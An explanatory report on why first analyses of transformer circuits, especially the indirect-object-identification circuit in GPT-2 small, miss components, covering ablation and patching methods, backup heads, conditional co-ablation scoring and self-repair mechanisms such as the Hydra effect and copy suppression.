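# Why first analyses of neural network circuits miss components, and how the missing ones are found

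## What a circuit is and how researchers find one

A circuit is the set of parts inside a trained neural network that together produce one particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers take a network's computation apart to try to recover the algorithms it has learned. They pick one narrow behaviour, interfere with the network's parts to see which ones matter, and then diagram the important parts and explain what each does. These diagrams are often incomplete. In several well-known cases, later experiments on the same network found parts that the first search had missed. Researchers miss parts mostly because of how they interfere with each part and what they then measure.

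### The parts of a transformer

The networks in this report are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the account of transformers that circuit research now relies on. Each token has a residual stream, a running sum that starts as a vector representing the token. Every component of the model reads from this sum and adds its own output to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the sum at the last token into logits, raw scores for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can split a logit into the contributions of separate components, after accounting for a rescaling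 step just before the final matrix.

Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and converts the results into weights that add up to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The head's output at token i is therefore W × Σ A(i, j) v(j), where A(i, j) is the weight of token j in the average for token i, and v(j) is the value at token j. An earlier component can influence a head through its queries or keys, which determine how much each token contributes, or through its values, which determine what information is moved.

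The heads in a layer work independently of one another. An MLP layer then transforms the information at each token separately, without moving any of it between tokens.

A model can be drawn as a graph with a node for each attention head and each MLP, and an edge wherever a later component can receive an earlier one's output. Because all the components share the residual stream, nearly every one connects to every later one. A circuit is a small part of this graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They point out that which circuit is found depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and scores the result, and they warn against speaking of "the" circuit for a behaviour as if there could be only one.

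### Removing, swapping and tracing

The crudest way to test a component is ablation, which means replacing its output and checking what the model can no longer do. There are three common replacements. Suppose that a head's output, measured along some direction, is 6 when the right answer is "Mary" and 4 when it is "John". Zero ablation sets it to 0, a value the head never takes on these prompts. Mean ablation sets it to 5, which removes the difference between the names but keeps what the prompts have in common. Resample ablation uses the head's value from another randomly chosen prompt, so it is sometimes 4 and sometimes 6.

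These ablations are not equally strong. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts them on one scale, where +1 is the component's normal value and −1 is its value for the opposite answer. On a "Mary" prompt in the example above, mean ablation gives 0 and zero ablation gives −5, which is far beyond reversing the signal. Resampling gives +1 or −1 depending on the draw, so it either does nothing or swaps the answer completely. Mean ablation can also fall outside the range from −1 to +1. It did so on 40% of the prompt pairs tested for one head in the language model GPT-2 small, and on 8% for another head in the same layer.

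Activation patching is more controlled. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves a component's output, and copies it into a run on a second prompt that differs in a single respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher can copy one component's output from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and check whether the model's scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". A component that only detects that the text is English, or that a place name should follow, has much the same output in both runs, so swapping it has little effect. The choice of the second prompt therefore determines which components the experiment can detect. An Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would pick out components that track the language and could miss the ones that retrieve the building's location.

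Patching works in two directions. In the Colosseum example, the first prompt is clean and the Louvre prompt is corrupted. Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run and shows which components the model needs to keep answering "Rome". Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run and shows which components are enough to restore the answer "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

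A component can affect the output directly or through later components. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish a component's total effect from its direct effect. Researchers measure the total effect by changing the component and letting everything after it react. To measure the direct effect, they let the change travel only along the residual stream to the final scores. Suppose one head copies "Mary" into the stream at the last token, and an earlier head only steers the copying head towards "Mary". Ablating either head hurts the answer, so both have a large total effect, but the steering head has almost no direct effect.

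Path patching distinguishes such cases because it changes what passes along one connection between components and leaves each component's other effects alone. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) explains the method with a network of two layers, f and g, each of which adds its output to a running sum. The network computes x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output: straight through, through f only, through g only, and through f and then g. Path patching puts a different input into one of the four places. If the output stays the same, that route doesn't affect it, even if f and g both matter on other routes.

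### Tracing one behaviour backwards

The best-known use of these tools is a study of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) investigated how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A simple way to solve the task is to collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

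GPT-2 small is good at this. Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Heimersheim and Nanda favour this measure for exploratory work because it is unaffected by components that raise both names' scores equally, and because the components' contributions very nearly sum to the total difference.

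Wang and colleagues computed the replacement values from sentences built from the same templates but with three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain information about the repetition, and mean ablation would leave in place some of the information it is meant to remove.

They then worked backwards from the output using path patching, a method they devised. Each test takes four runs. The first two record every component's output on the original sentence and on the three-name sentence. The third repeats the original sentence with one head's output switched to its three-name value and all other heads frozen at their original values, and records the resulting input to a chosen receiver later in the model. The fourth runs the original sentence again, replaces only the receiver's input with the recorded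 one, lets everything after it respond, and gives a new logit difference. Because the MLPs can respond in the third run, a head's "direct" effect in this study includes its effects through the MLPs between it and the receiver.

With the logits as receiver, patching the late heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (written as layer.head, counting from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference. These heads attend from the last token mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads because they copy the name they attend to. When the researchers passed a name through each head's value and output matrices, that name ranked among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These two are negative name movers, which attend to names in the same way but lower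 their scores. The researchers guess that these heads make the model less confident and so limit the loss from confident mistakes.

To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", the researchers turned to the query at the last token, because the name movers' values seem only to copy and the key at "Mary" cannot contain much about a repetition that comes later in the sentence. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, here "John"). When all four were patched at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of signal, one about which name to avoid and one about where that name first appeared. By reversing the two separately, the researchers found that the logit difference is roughly 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where position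 and name are each +1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, so position has more than twice the effect of name.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but output the position of the first, so some earlier head must have written that information there. Patching into their values pointed to four heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, are duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, are induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". An induction head can find that word only if something has already marked it as following "John", and path patching into the induction heads' keys identified two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, that do this. Wang and colleagues found three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, when they examined the keys of the S-inhibition heads as well as their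 values. These have blurrier attention patterns but belong to the same families. So even within the first study, the number of heads found depended on which inputs the researchers thought to patch.

| Group | Heads | Part in the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
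| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect the repetition directly |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect it through the word after the first occurrence |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark that word as the one following the name |
| Backup name movers | eight further heads | Copy the name once the name movers are gone |

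The full text of *Interpretability in the Wild* lists 26 heads individually, although the abstract on the NeurIPS website gives the total as 28. The researchers found the eight backup heads only after removing the name movers. The list doesn't include MLPs because the researchers concentrated on attention heads and left a closer study of MLPs for later.

Automated tools also work backward from the output. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that starts there, finds the edges into the output that matter, and moves on to the components those edges come from.

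### Three standards for a finished circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Here M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the mean logit difference. F(C) is the mean logit difference after mean ablation removes everything outside the circuit.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the model on its own, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score of 3.56. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, note that the circuit was defined by its connections but the test ablated whole heads. They show that such choices strongly affect the score, so the 87% is less reliable than it looks.

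A circuit can also be faithful and still lack half the mechanism. Imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Someone who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness is the criterion meant to catch this. It requires circuit and model to stay alike after the same damage to both: for every set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

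|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the imaginary model, let K be the whole of the sub-circuit that the researcher found. Nothing is left of the circuit, the model carries on with the other copy, and the score is large. The difficulty is the word "every". A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so researchers can only sample them or search for bad ones, and in the 2022 study a deliberate search did find sets with large gaps.

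Minimality guards against the opposite fault, which is including components that do nothing. For each component v there should be some set K, not containing v, for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large. K is removed first because removing v alone may have little effect while other components with a similar function remain. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 7.9 lowered F from 0.92 to 0.24. All 26 heads passed such a test, though for some the change was barely 1% of the model's original logit difference.

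### Why GPT-2 small is still the test case

GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and has 124 million parameters, far fewer than the language models now in use. Researchers keep returning to it because showing that a search missed a component requires a list of known components, and the list for its IOI circuit is the most detailed for any circuit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, call IOI the most replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature, and they validated six discovery algorithms by comparing the heads each one found with the known groups. Ahmad and colleagues applied their theory of ablation to the same circuit because other researchers had already established the roles of its heads. In November 2026, *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) still used IOI for its language-model experiments, on GPT-2 small and five more versions of it trained from different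 random starting points.

Even the published analysis of the best-documented circuit can't be assumed to be fully correct. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent that works out what the components of a known circuit do, and graded it against six published human analyses. One of these covered the IOI circuit, which has 18 heads when the backup heads are excluded. In some cases where the agent and the human analysis disagreed, the evidence favored the agent. For example, an earlier study of the IOI task in a different model, Pythia-160M, had labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head, but over 150 ordinary text samples, that head attended most strongly to the previous token only 42% of the time.

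## Removing the known heads and searching again

The most direct way to look for missing components is to remove the ones already found and search again. Wang and colleagues did this with the IOI circuit. Most jobs in that circuit are shared by several heads, so they wanted to check that they hadn't missed any name movers, the heads that write "Mary" to the output.

When the researchers ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 out of 3.56. These heads have the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference, so the model should have lost most of its ability to choose between the names, but other heads were now producing the answer. To find them, the researchers repeated their first path-patching experiment, with the logits as receiver, in the model without its name movers. Heads that had contributed only slightly in the intact model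 were now the main contributors.

### The eight backup heads

The repeated search also found heads that the researchers already knew about. Some S-inhibition heads had a positive direct effect. The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now raised it. Wang and colleagues kept only the heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%. They named these eight heads backup name movers. They call the selection arbitrary and report that the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves, so the number eight reflects the cutoff more than a natural boundary.

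The researchers then examined these heads with the name movers present. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and copy both, so they have little effect on the difference between the names. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and writes "John", the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". The paper's main text describes it as copying that name, but the appendix describes it as writing negatively. Searching the intact model for heads resembling name movers would have found about half of the eight.

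*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that the name movers are in earlier layers than their backups, so the backups can react when the name movers' output is missing from the residual stream. That explanation works for six of the eight backups. The other two, heads 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Heads in the same layer work independently, so removing the name movers can't change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. If their effect grows, later parts of the model must be responding differently to the same output.

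A faithfulness test would not have prompted this search. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with no backup or negative name movers. On its own, its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's differed by 0.46. The researchers saw the simpler circuit's weakness only when they removed the same heads from it and from the model, and the model kept a much higher logit difference.

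### Why ablating one head at a time misses a backup

Suppose a model has a primary head P and a backup head B, and an analyst measures the logit difference with and without each.

| | B present | B removed | Effect of removing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P present | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| P removed | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

In the intact model, removing B has no effect, so B looks irrelevant. With P gone, removing B has an effect of 2.4. The table also shows that the analyst would underrate P. Removing P alone has an effect of only 0.1, because B compensates for it, but with B already gone the effect is 2.5. Any search that changes one component at a time has trouble when either of two components can do the same job.

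The name movers and their backups show a milder form of the pattern. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of removing each head alone (0.67).

That drop of 0.28 is 11% of the intact score of 2.57 in Gong and colleagues' experiment, whereas Wang and colleagues saw a 5% drop after removing the same three heads. Gong and colleagues used one sentence template instead of the fifteen that Wang and colleagues used. This difference in prompts must explain why the intact scores differ (2.57 against 3.56), since those were measured before any ablation. Gong and colleagues also used zero ablation, which can do more damage than the mean ablation that Wang and colleagues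 used. In separate tests, Gong and colleagues tried other kinds of ablation and two other templates, but they report only how these changes affected their search for backups, not the drop in logit difference. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between 5% and 11% comes from the prompts and how much from the ablation.

### Turning the check into a score

Wang and colleagues read their backups off a second round of path patching and chose a cutoff by hand. Gong and colleagues turned the comparison in the table above into a score for every head, which they call conditional co-ablation. The analyst supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers. For each remaining head u, the method measures how much ablating u changes the output with S present, measures it again with S removed, and subtracts:

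score(u) = E(change from ablating u with S removed) − E(change from ablating u with S present)

A backup head gets a high score because its effect grows when the known heads are removed. An irrelevant head scores about zero because it has little effect either way. The subtraction is meant to give a score of about zero to any head that matters equally in both conditions, however important it is.

The function E measures the size of a change across the whole vocabulary, so the method doesn't need to know which answer is right. If ablation changes the logit of token i by v(i), and the intact model gives that token probability p(i), then

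E(v) = Σ p(i) × (v(i) − m)², where m = Σ p(i) × v(i),

averaged over the prompts. This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by how probable each token was to begin with. Subtracting the mean m matters because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. Suppose that "Mary" and "John" are the only tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Taking 1 off both logits gives E = 0. Taking 1 off the logit of "Mary" alone gives 0.09.

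The subtraction also captures combinations of heads that the analyst never tests separately. In the example with P and B, removing both has an effect of 2.5, while removing them separately has effects of 0.1 and 0. The remaining 2.4 comes from their interaction and is exactly how much B's effect grows when P is removed. With three name movers, a candidate can interact with any one of them, any two, or all three, for seven combinations in total. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in the candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all seven. The method gives only that sum, so it can't show which name mover a backup stands in for.

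They also prove that a common kind of score can fail if the analyst never removes the primary set. Such scores use a head's activation, the gradient of the output with respect to it, and the effect of ablating it alone, all measured in the intact model. The proof is a small counterexample, a model whose output contains the term

[q + (1 − q) × b] × w

In this formula, w is the push towards the right answer, q is 1 while the primary set is present and 0 once it is removed, and b is the backup's activation, which is 1. Another head, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the factor (1 − q) is zero, so ablating b changes nothing and its gradient is zero. The same is true of n, so any score computed from these measurements rates the two heads equally. When q is 0, w depends entirely on b.

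The counterexample relies on a completely dormant backup, but real backups are partly active. The eight IOI backups together directly add 0.57 to the logit difference while the name movers are still in place. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that ablation releases an opposition already at work in the intact model, rather than switching compensation on. They found this opposition in seven of the ten IOI heads their intervention could reach.

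The number of runs needed to score the heads grows linearly with the number of heads. Each candidate needs two runs over the prompts, and all candidates share two more, one with the model intact and one with the primary set removed. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so the total is 284 runs. Testing every pair of its 144 heads would take more than 10,000 runs. On a single GPU with 48 prompts, scoring took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. An analyst who adds newly found heads to the primary set and searches again can reuse all the measurements from the intact model.

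### How well the score finds the known backups

Gong and colleagues tested how highly their score ranked the eight known backups among the 141 candidates. They report the result as ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a random one of the other candidates. A random ranking gets 0.5 on average and a perfect one gets 1.

| Heads ranked by | Model used | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
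| Effect of ablating the head alone | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based attribution | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head with the name movers gone | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Change in direct contribution to the logit difference | Both | 0.971 |
| Co-activation with the name movers | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the indirect object | Intact | 0.96 |

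Gradient-based attribution uses the slope of the logit difference to estimate the effect of ablating a head, without actually ablating it. The best version reached 0.665 in the intact model. When the researchers computed the same score before and after removing the name movers and took the difference, it reached 0.938. Looking only at the damaged model helps somewhat, but the large gain comes from comparing the two states, however one measures a head's importance. For a large model, comparing gradient-based scores may be the better choice because it needs far fewer runs, although the analyst must specify the right answer.

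The last two rows of the table show methods that use only the intact model and do about as well as conditional co-ablation. Co-activation measures whether a head's output is large on the same prompts as the name movers' outputs, and attention to the indirect object measures how strongly a head attends to "Mary" from the last token. These results don't contradict the proof, because the methods use information that it excludes, either which heads a candidate resembles or what a name mover does. The figure of 0.665 is therefore the best result for methods that score each head's importance by itself. An analyst who understands what the known heads do can find many of the missing ones by looking for heads that do the same.

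A ROC-AUC of 0.941 also makes the top of the ranking seem more accurate than it is. Only four of the eight known backups are among the eight highest-scoring heads, and about six are in the top twenty. A variant that divides the two effects instead of subtracting them did better, placing all eight in the top twenty, though the difference between the two variants' ROC-AUCs could be due to chance. The unlabelled heads near the top may be false positives or backups that fell below the cutoff in 2022.

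Some evidence supports the second possibility. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then froze chosen heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that those heads couldn't respond to the removal. Freezing the eight known backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57. Freezing the eight top-scoring heads lowered it by 0.90, even though only half of them are known backups. The heads' direct contributions also support this possibility. When the name movers were removed, the combined direct contribution of the known backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. That of all the other remaining heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39. So the known backups supply only about half of the heads' direct compensation. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of a single attention head, found that negative heads also compensate, by a different mechanism from the backups.

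The test is partly circular, because Wang and colleagues found the eight backups by removing the name movers. This is probably why the change in direct contribution, which is close to their original measurement, does best. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list without removing anything. They selected heads that attend to "Mary" and copy names but contribute little to the answer in the intact model. This gave three known backups and two other heads, 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 at ranking these five, while ablating heads one at a time scored 0.444, below chance. After the name movers were removed, the contributions of the five also grew more than those of similar heads in the same layers, which makes 11.1 and 11.6 good candidates for the list of backups.

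### Choosing which heads to remove

The score might pick out heads that become sensitive whenever the model is damaged. To check, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the score ranked the known backups at about 0.40 on average, slightly worse than chance. Comparable damage from removing other heads therefore does not make the backups stand out.

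The analyst therefore has to find a good primary set without help from the method. Omitting some relevant heads from this set does less harm than including unrelated ones. Removing only one name mover gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Adding one unrelated head to the set of three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. It seems wiser to start with the few heads whose role is clearest than with everything that might belong to the circuit.

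Gong and colleagues also tested whether the heads they found make the circuit more complete. They removed the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and compared how much the logit difference fell in each. For a circuit without the backups, the two drops differed by 0.47. Adding the eight top-scoring heads reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. With the known backups instead, the gap was 0.30.

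This is an improvement, but a small gap doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal produced the smallest gap, 0.18, even though only one of the eight heads it selected was a known backup. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test that compared, prompt by prompt, removing the name movers and the eight selected heads with removing the name movers and the known backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart on average when conditional co-ablation selected the heads, 1.24 when they were selected at random, and 1.71 when they were ranked only by their effect after the removal. Conditional co-ablation did best of the three, but its lead over random selection is modest.

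### Results on other models

No other model has a published list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues used a different test on eight models, from Pythia-160M to Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model random token sequences that repeat once, and removed its four strongest induction heads, which help the model continue a repeated sequence. Then they removed ten more heads chosen by each method and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the second copy.

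The heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in all eight models, by factors of 1.9 to 22, but more damage than the model's next ten induction heads in only five. Averaged over model families, the factor relative to random heads was 6.7, compared with 6.9 for the best gradient-based method, which used only the intact model. The large advantage on the IOI task therefore doesn't carry over. The test also doesn't separate backups, which become important after the removal, from heads that already mattered in the intact model.

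Another experiment tested backups more directly. The researchers removed four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, using three kinds of prompt for each, and froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it contributed to the recovery. The conditional co-ablation scores agreed with these measurements in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. For now, the method is best used to shortlist heads for closer testing.

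### A search that found no backup

Repeating the search can also turn up nothing. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how models decide whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, such as "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing, such as "storm". In GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3), the researchers compared the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people with that of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

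To find a circuit, the researchers used gradients to estimate how much each edge between components mattered. They then copied the highest-ranked edges from the "inspected" run into the "flooded" run, adding more until these restored at least 85% of the difference between the two. The resulting circuits used about 2% to 13% of each model's edges, and most of their important components were MLPs.

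Punzo and colleagues then deleted each circuit and ran the same search on the remaining edges. The best new circuit restored no more than about 0.04% of the difference in any model. When they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best new circuits restored between 1.6% and 5.6%. There was little for this search to find, because cutting the 20 edges left the whole model with only 1.4% to 5.6% of the effect. In the IOI case, by contrast, 95% of the logit difference survived the removal, so some other part of the model had to be producing it.

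The result is good evidence against a compact backup that takes over when the main circuit fails. Punzo and colleagues note that it doesn't rule out redundancy spread over a much larger set of edges, or a backup that would show up only with a different measure or different sentences.

The way they removed the circuit may also have hidden a backup. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP, and a backup might well depend on the same connection for information about which verb the sentence contains. Wang and colleagues found that the first MLP was the only one whose removal badly hurt GPT-2 small's performance on the IOI task. Cutting the connection to it could disable both the main route and the backup. A fairer search would remove only the late MLPs that contribute most directly to the output, much as Wang and colleagues removed the name movers but left the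 earlier heads that influence them in place.

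## Why the rest of the model compensates for a removed head

GPT-2 small kept 95% of its logit difference without its three name movers because other components made up for most of the loss. This compensation is called self-repair, and it makes an ablated component look less important than it is. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step so the network learns not to depend on any one of them. They had seen self-repair in one model on one task, and left open whether it happens elsewhere.

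### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a model more than 50 times the size of GPT-2 small and trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". On each prompt they ablated one attention layer or MLP layer at a time, replacing its output at the last token with its output on other prompts. They compared the layer's total and direct effects on the logit of the answer the model ranked highest.

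For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect, because later layers changed in ways that offset the loss. Without this compensation, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct one, since ablation removes the layer's direct effect and can also disrupt later layers that use its output. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when it loses one.

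Late MLPs also compensated, but in a different way. They tended to lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once the layer promoting that answer was ablated. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The pattern was clearest at layer 23 of 32, where the ablated layer's direct effect predicted 92% of the variance in the later layers' response. Almost all of that response came from MLPs. A search by total effect will therefore rank layers too low when later layers compensate for them.

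These results show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still have strengthened it in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by accident, which would favor networks that still perform well when a component fails.

They also use a toy model to show that two different mechanisms can hide a component. Suppose a component normally outputs 5 and a later one reacts to it. In the first mechanism, called erasure, the later component always outputs the negative of what it receives, so the sum is 0 before and after the ablation. In the second, the later component outputs nothing when it receives 5 and outputs 5 when it receives anything else, so the sum is 5 before and after the ablation. Ablation alone therefore can't show whether the later component was cancelling the first one's output all along or only began to replace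 it after the ablation.

### How much later components repair

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

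The researchers ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text like its training data, and ran similar tests on other models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model made up for very little of the lost contribution, and sometimes for more than all of it, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. Head 20.14 of Pythia-410M has a sizeable direct effect on many tokens, but that effect had no clear relation to the loss from ablating the head. An average such as McGrath and colleagues' 70% therefore can't serve as a correction factor for a particular head on a particular prompt.

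Rushing and Nanda think this compensation does limited harm to circuit discovery. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when compensation hides part of their effect. Mistakes are more likely among borderline components and on narrow tasks where the compensation is nearly complete, such as the IOI task.

### Repair by rescaling

Some of the repair happens even when no later head or MLP can react. In the Pythia models, the heads in the last layer run in parallel with the last MLP, so only the rescaling step and the final matrix come after them. Ablating these heads still lowered the logit by less than their direct effect.

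The rescaling step divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Let r be the stream at the last token, d the change in it when the researcher ablates the head, and u the direction that the final matrix uses to score the right token. Before the ablation, the logit is r·u / S. Afterwards it is (r + d)·u / S′, where S′ is the new scale. Writing ΔDE for d·u / S, the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale, and subtracting gives

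change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the scale stayed the same, the first term would be zero and the logit would change by exactly ΔDE. But ablation usually shortens the residual stream vector, which makes S/S′ greater than 1. The vector gets shorter because the head's normal output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, and its replacement doesn't.

If the logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the lost direct effect is 0.5, the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31, so 0.19 of the lost 0.5 has been offset. This happens because the contributions of all the other components grow by 2%, without any of them taking over the head's job.

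How often the ratio exceeds 1 depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda measured it on the tokens where head 11.2 of Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects. It was above 1 on 91% of them with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. An analyst can remove this kind of repair by holding the scale at its original value. The repair also matters less when the measure is a logit difference, because the rescaling then acts on the difference. The average logit difference on the IOI task is 3.56, so a ratio of 1.02 adds only about 0.07.

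Across several models, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This average covers the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, with values below 0% or above 100% set to the nearest limit. Without those limits, a few extreme values dominate the average, so the researchers treat it as a rough indication.

### Components that stop pushing back

Other self-repair comes from components that were counteracting the ablated one. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 0.7. Together they add 0.3. If a researcher removes the head, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

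The researchers traced much of the compensation to a few neurons at a time. Each MLP layer in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, but on more than 40% of the tokens tested, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the direct effect of head 30.8. The neurons that compensated often differed between texts, so they can't be reduced to a short, fixed list of backups. When the researchers ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens. They also estimate that around 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly in ways that largely cancel out.

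Attention heads can also counteract earlier parts of the model. *Copy Suppression*, by McDougall and colleagues, studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. Wang and colleagues had suggested that these heads hedge the model's predictions on the IOI task. *Copy Suppression* gives a more general account. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a repeat of "love". Head 10.7 detects that prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

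The head's weights support this account. The researchers fed the head a signal predicting one token and compared how strongly it would attend to every token in the vocabulary. For 96% of tokens, it would attend most strongly to the predicted token. For 85% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect on ordinary text remained.

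On the IOI task, the name movers predict the right answer, "Mary", and head 10.7 suppresses it. When the name movers are removed, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so 10.7 suppresses it less. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the self-repair by later heads when the name movers are missing. These two negative heads also compensate for each other. When 10.7 is removed, 11.10 suppresses a token more because 10.7 has not already suppressed it.

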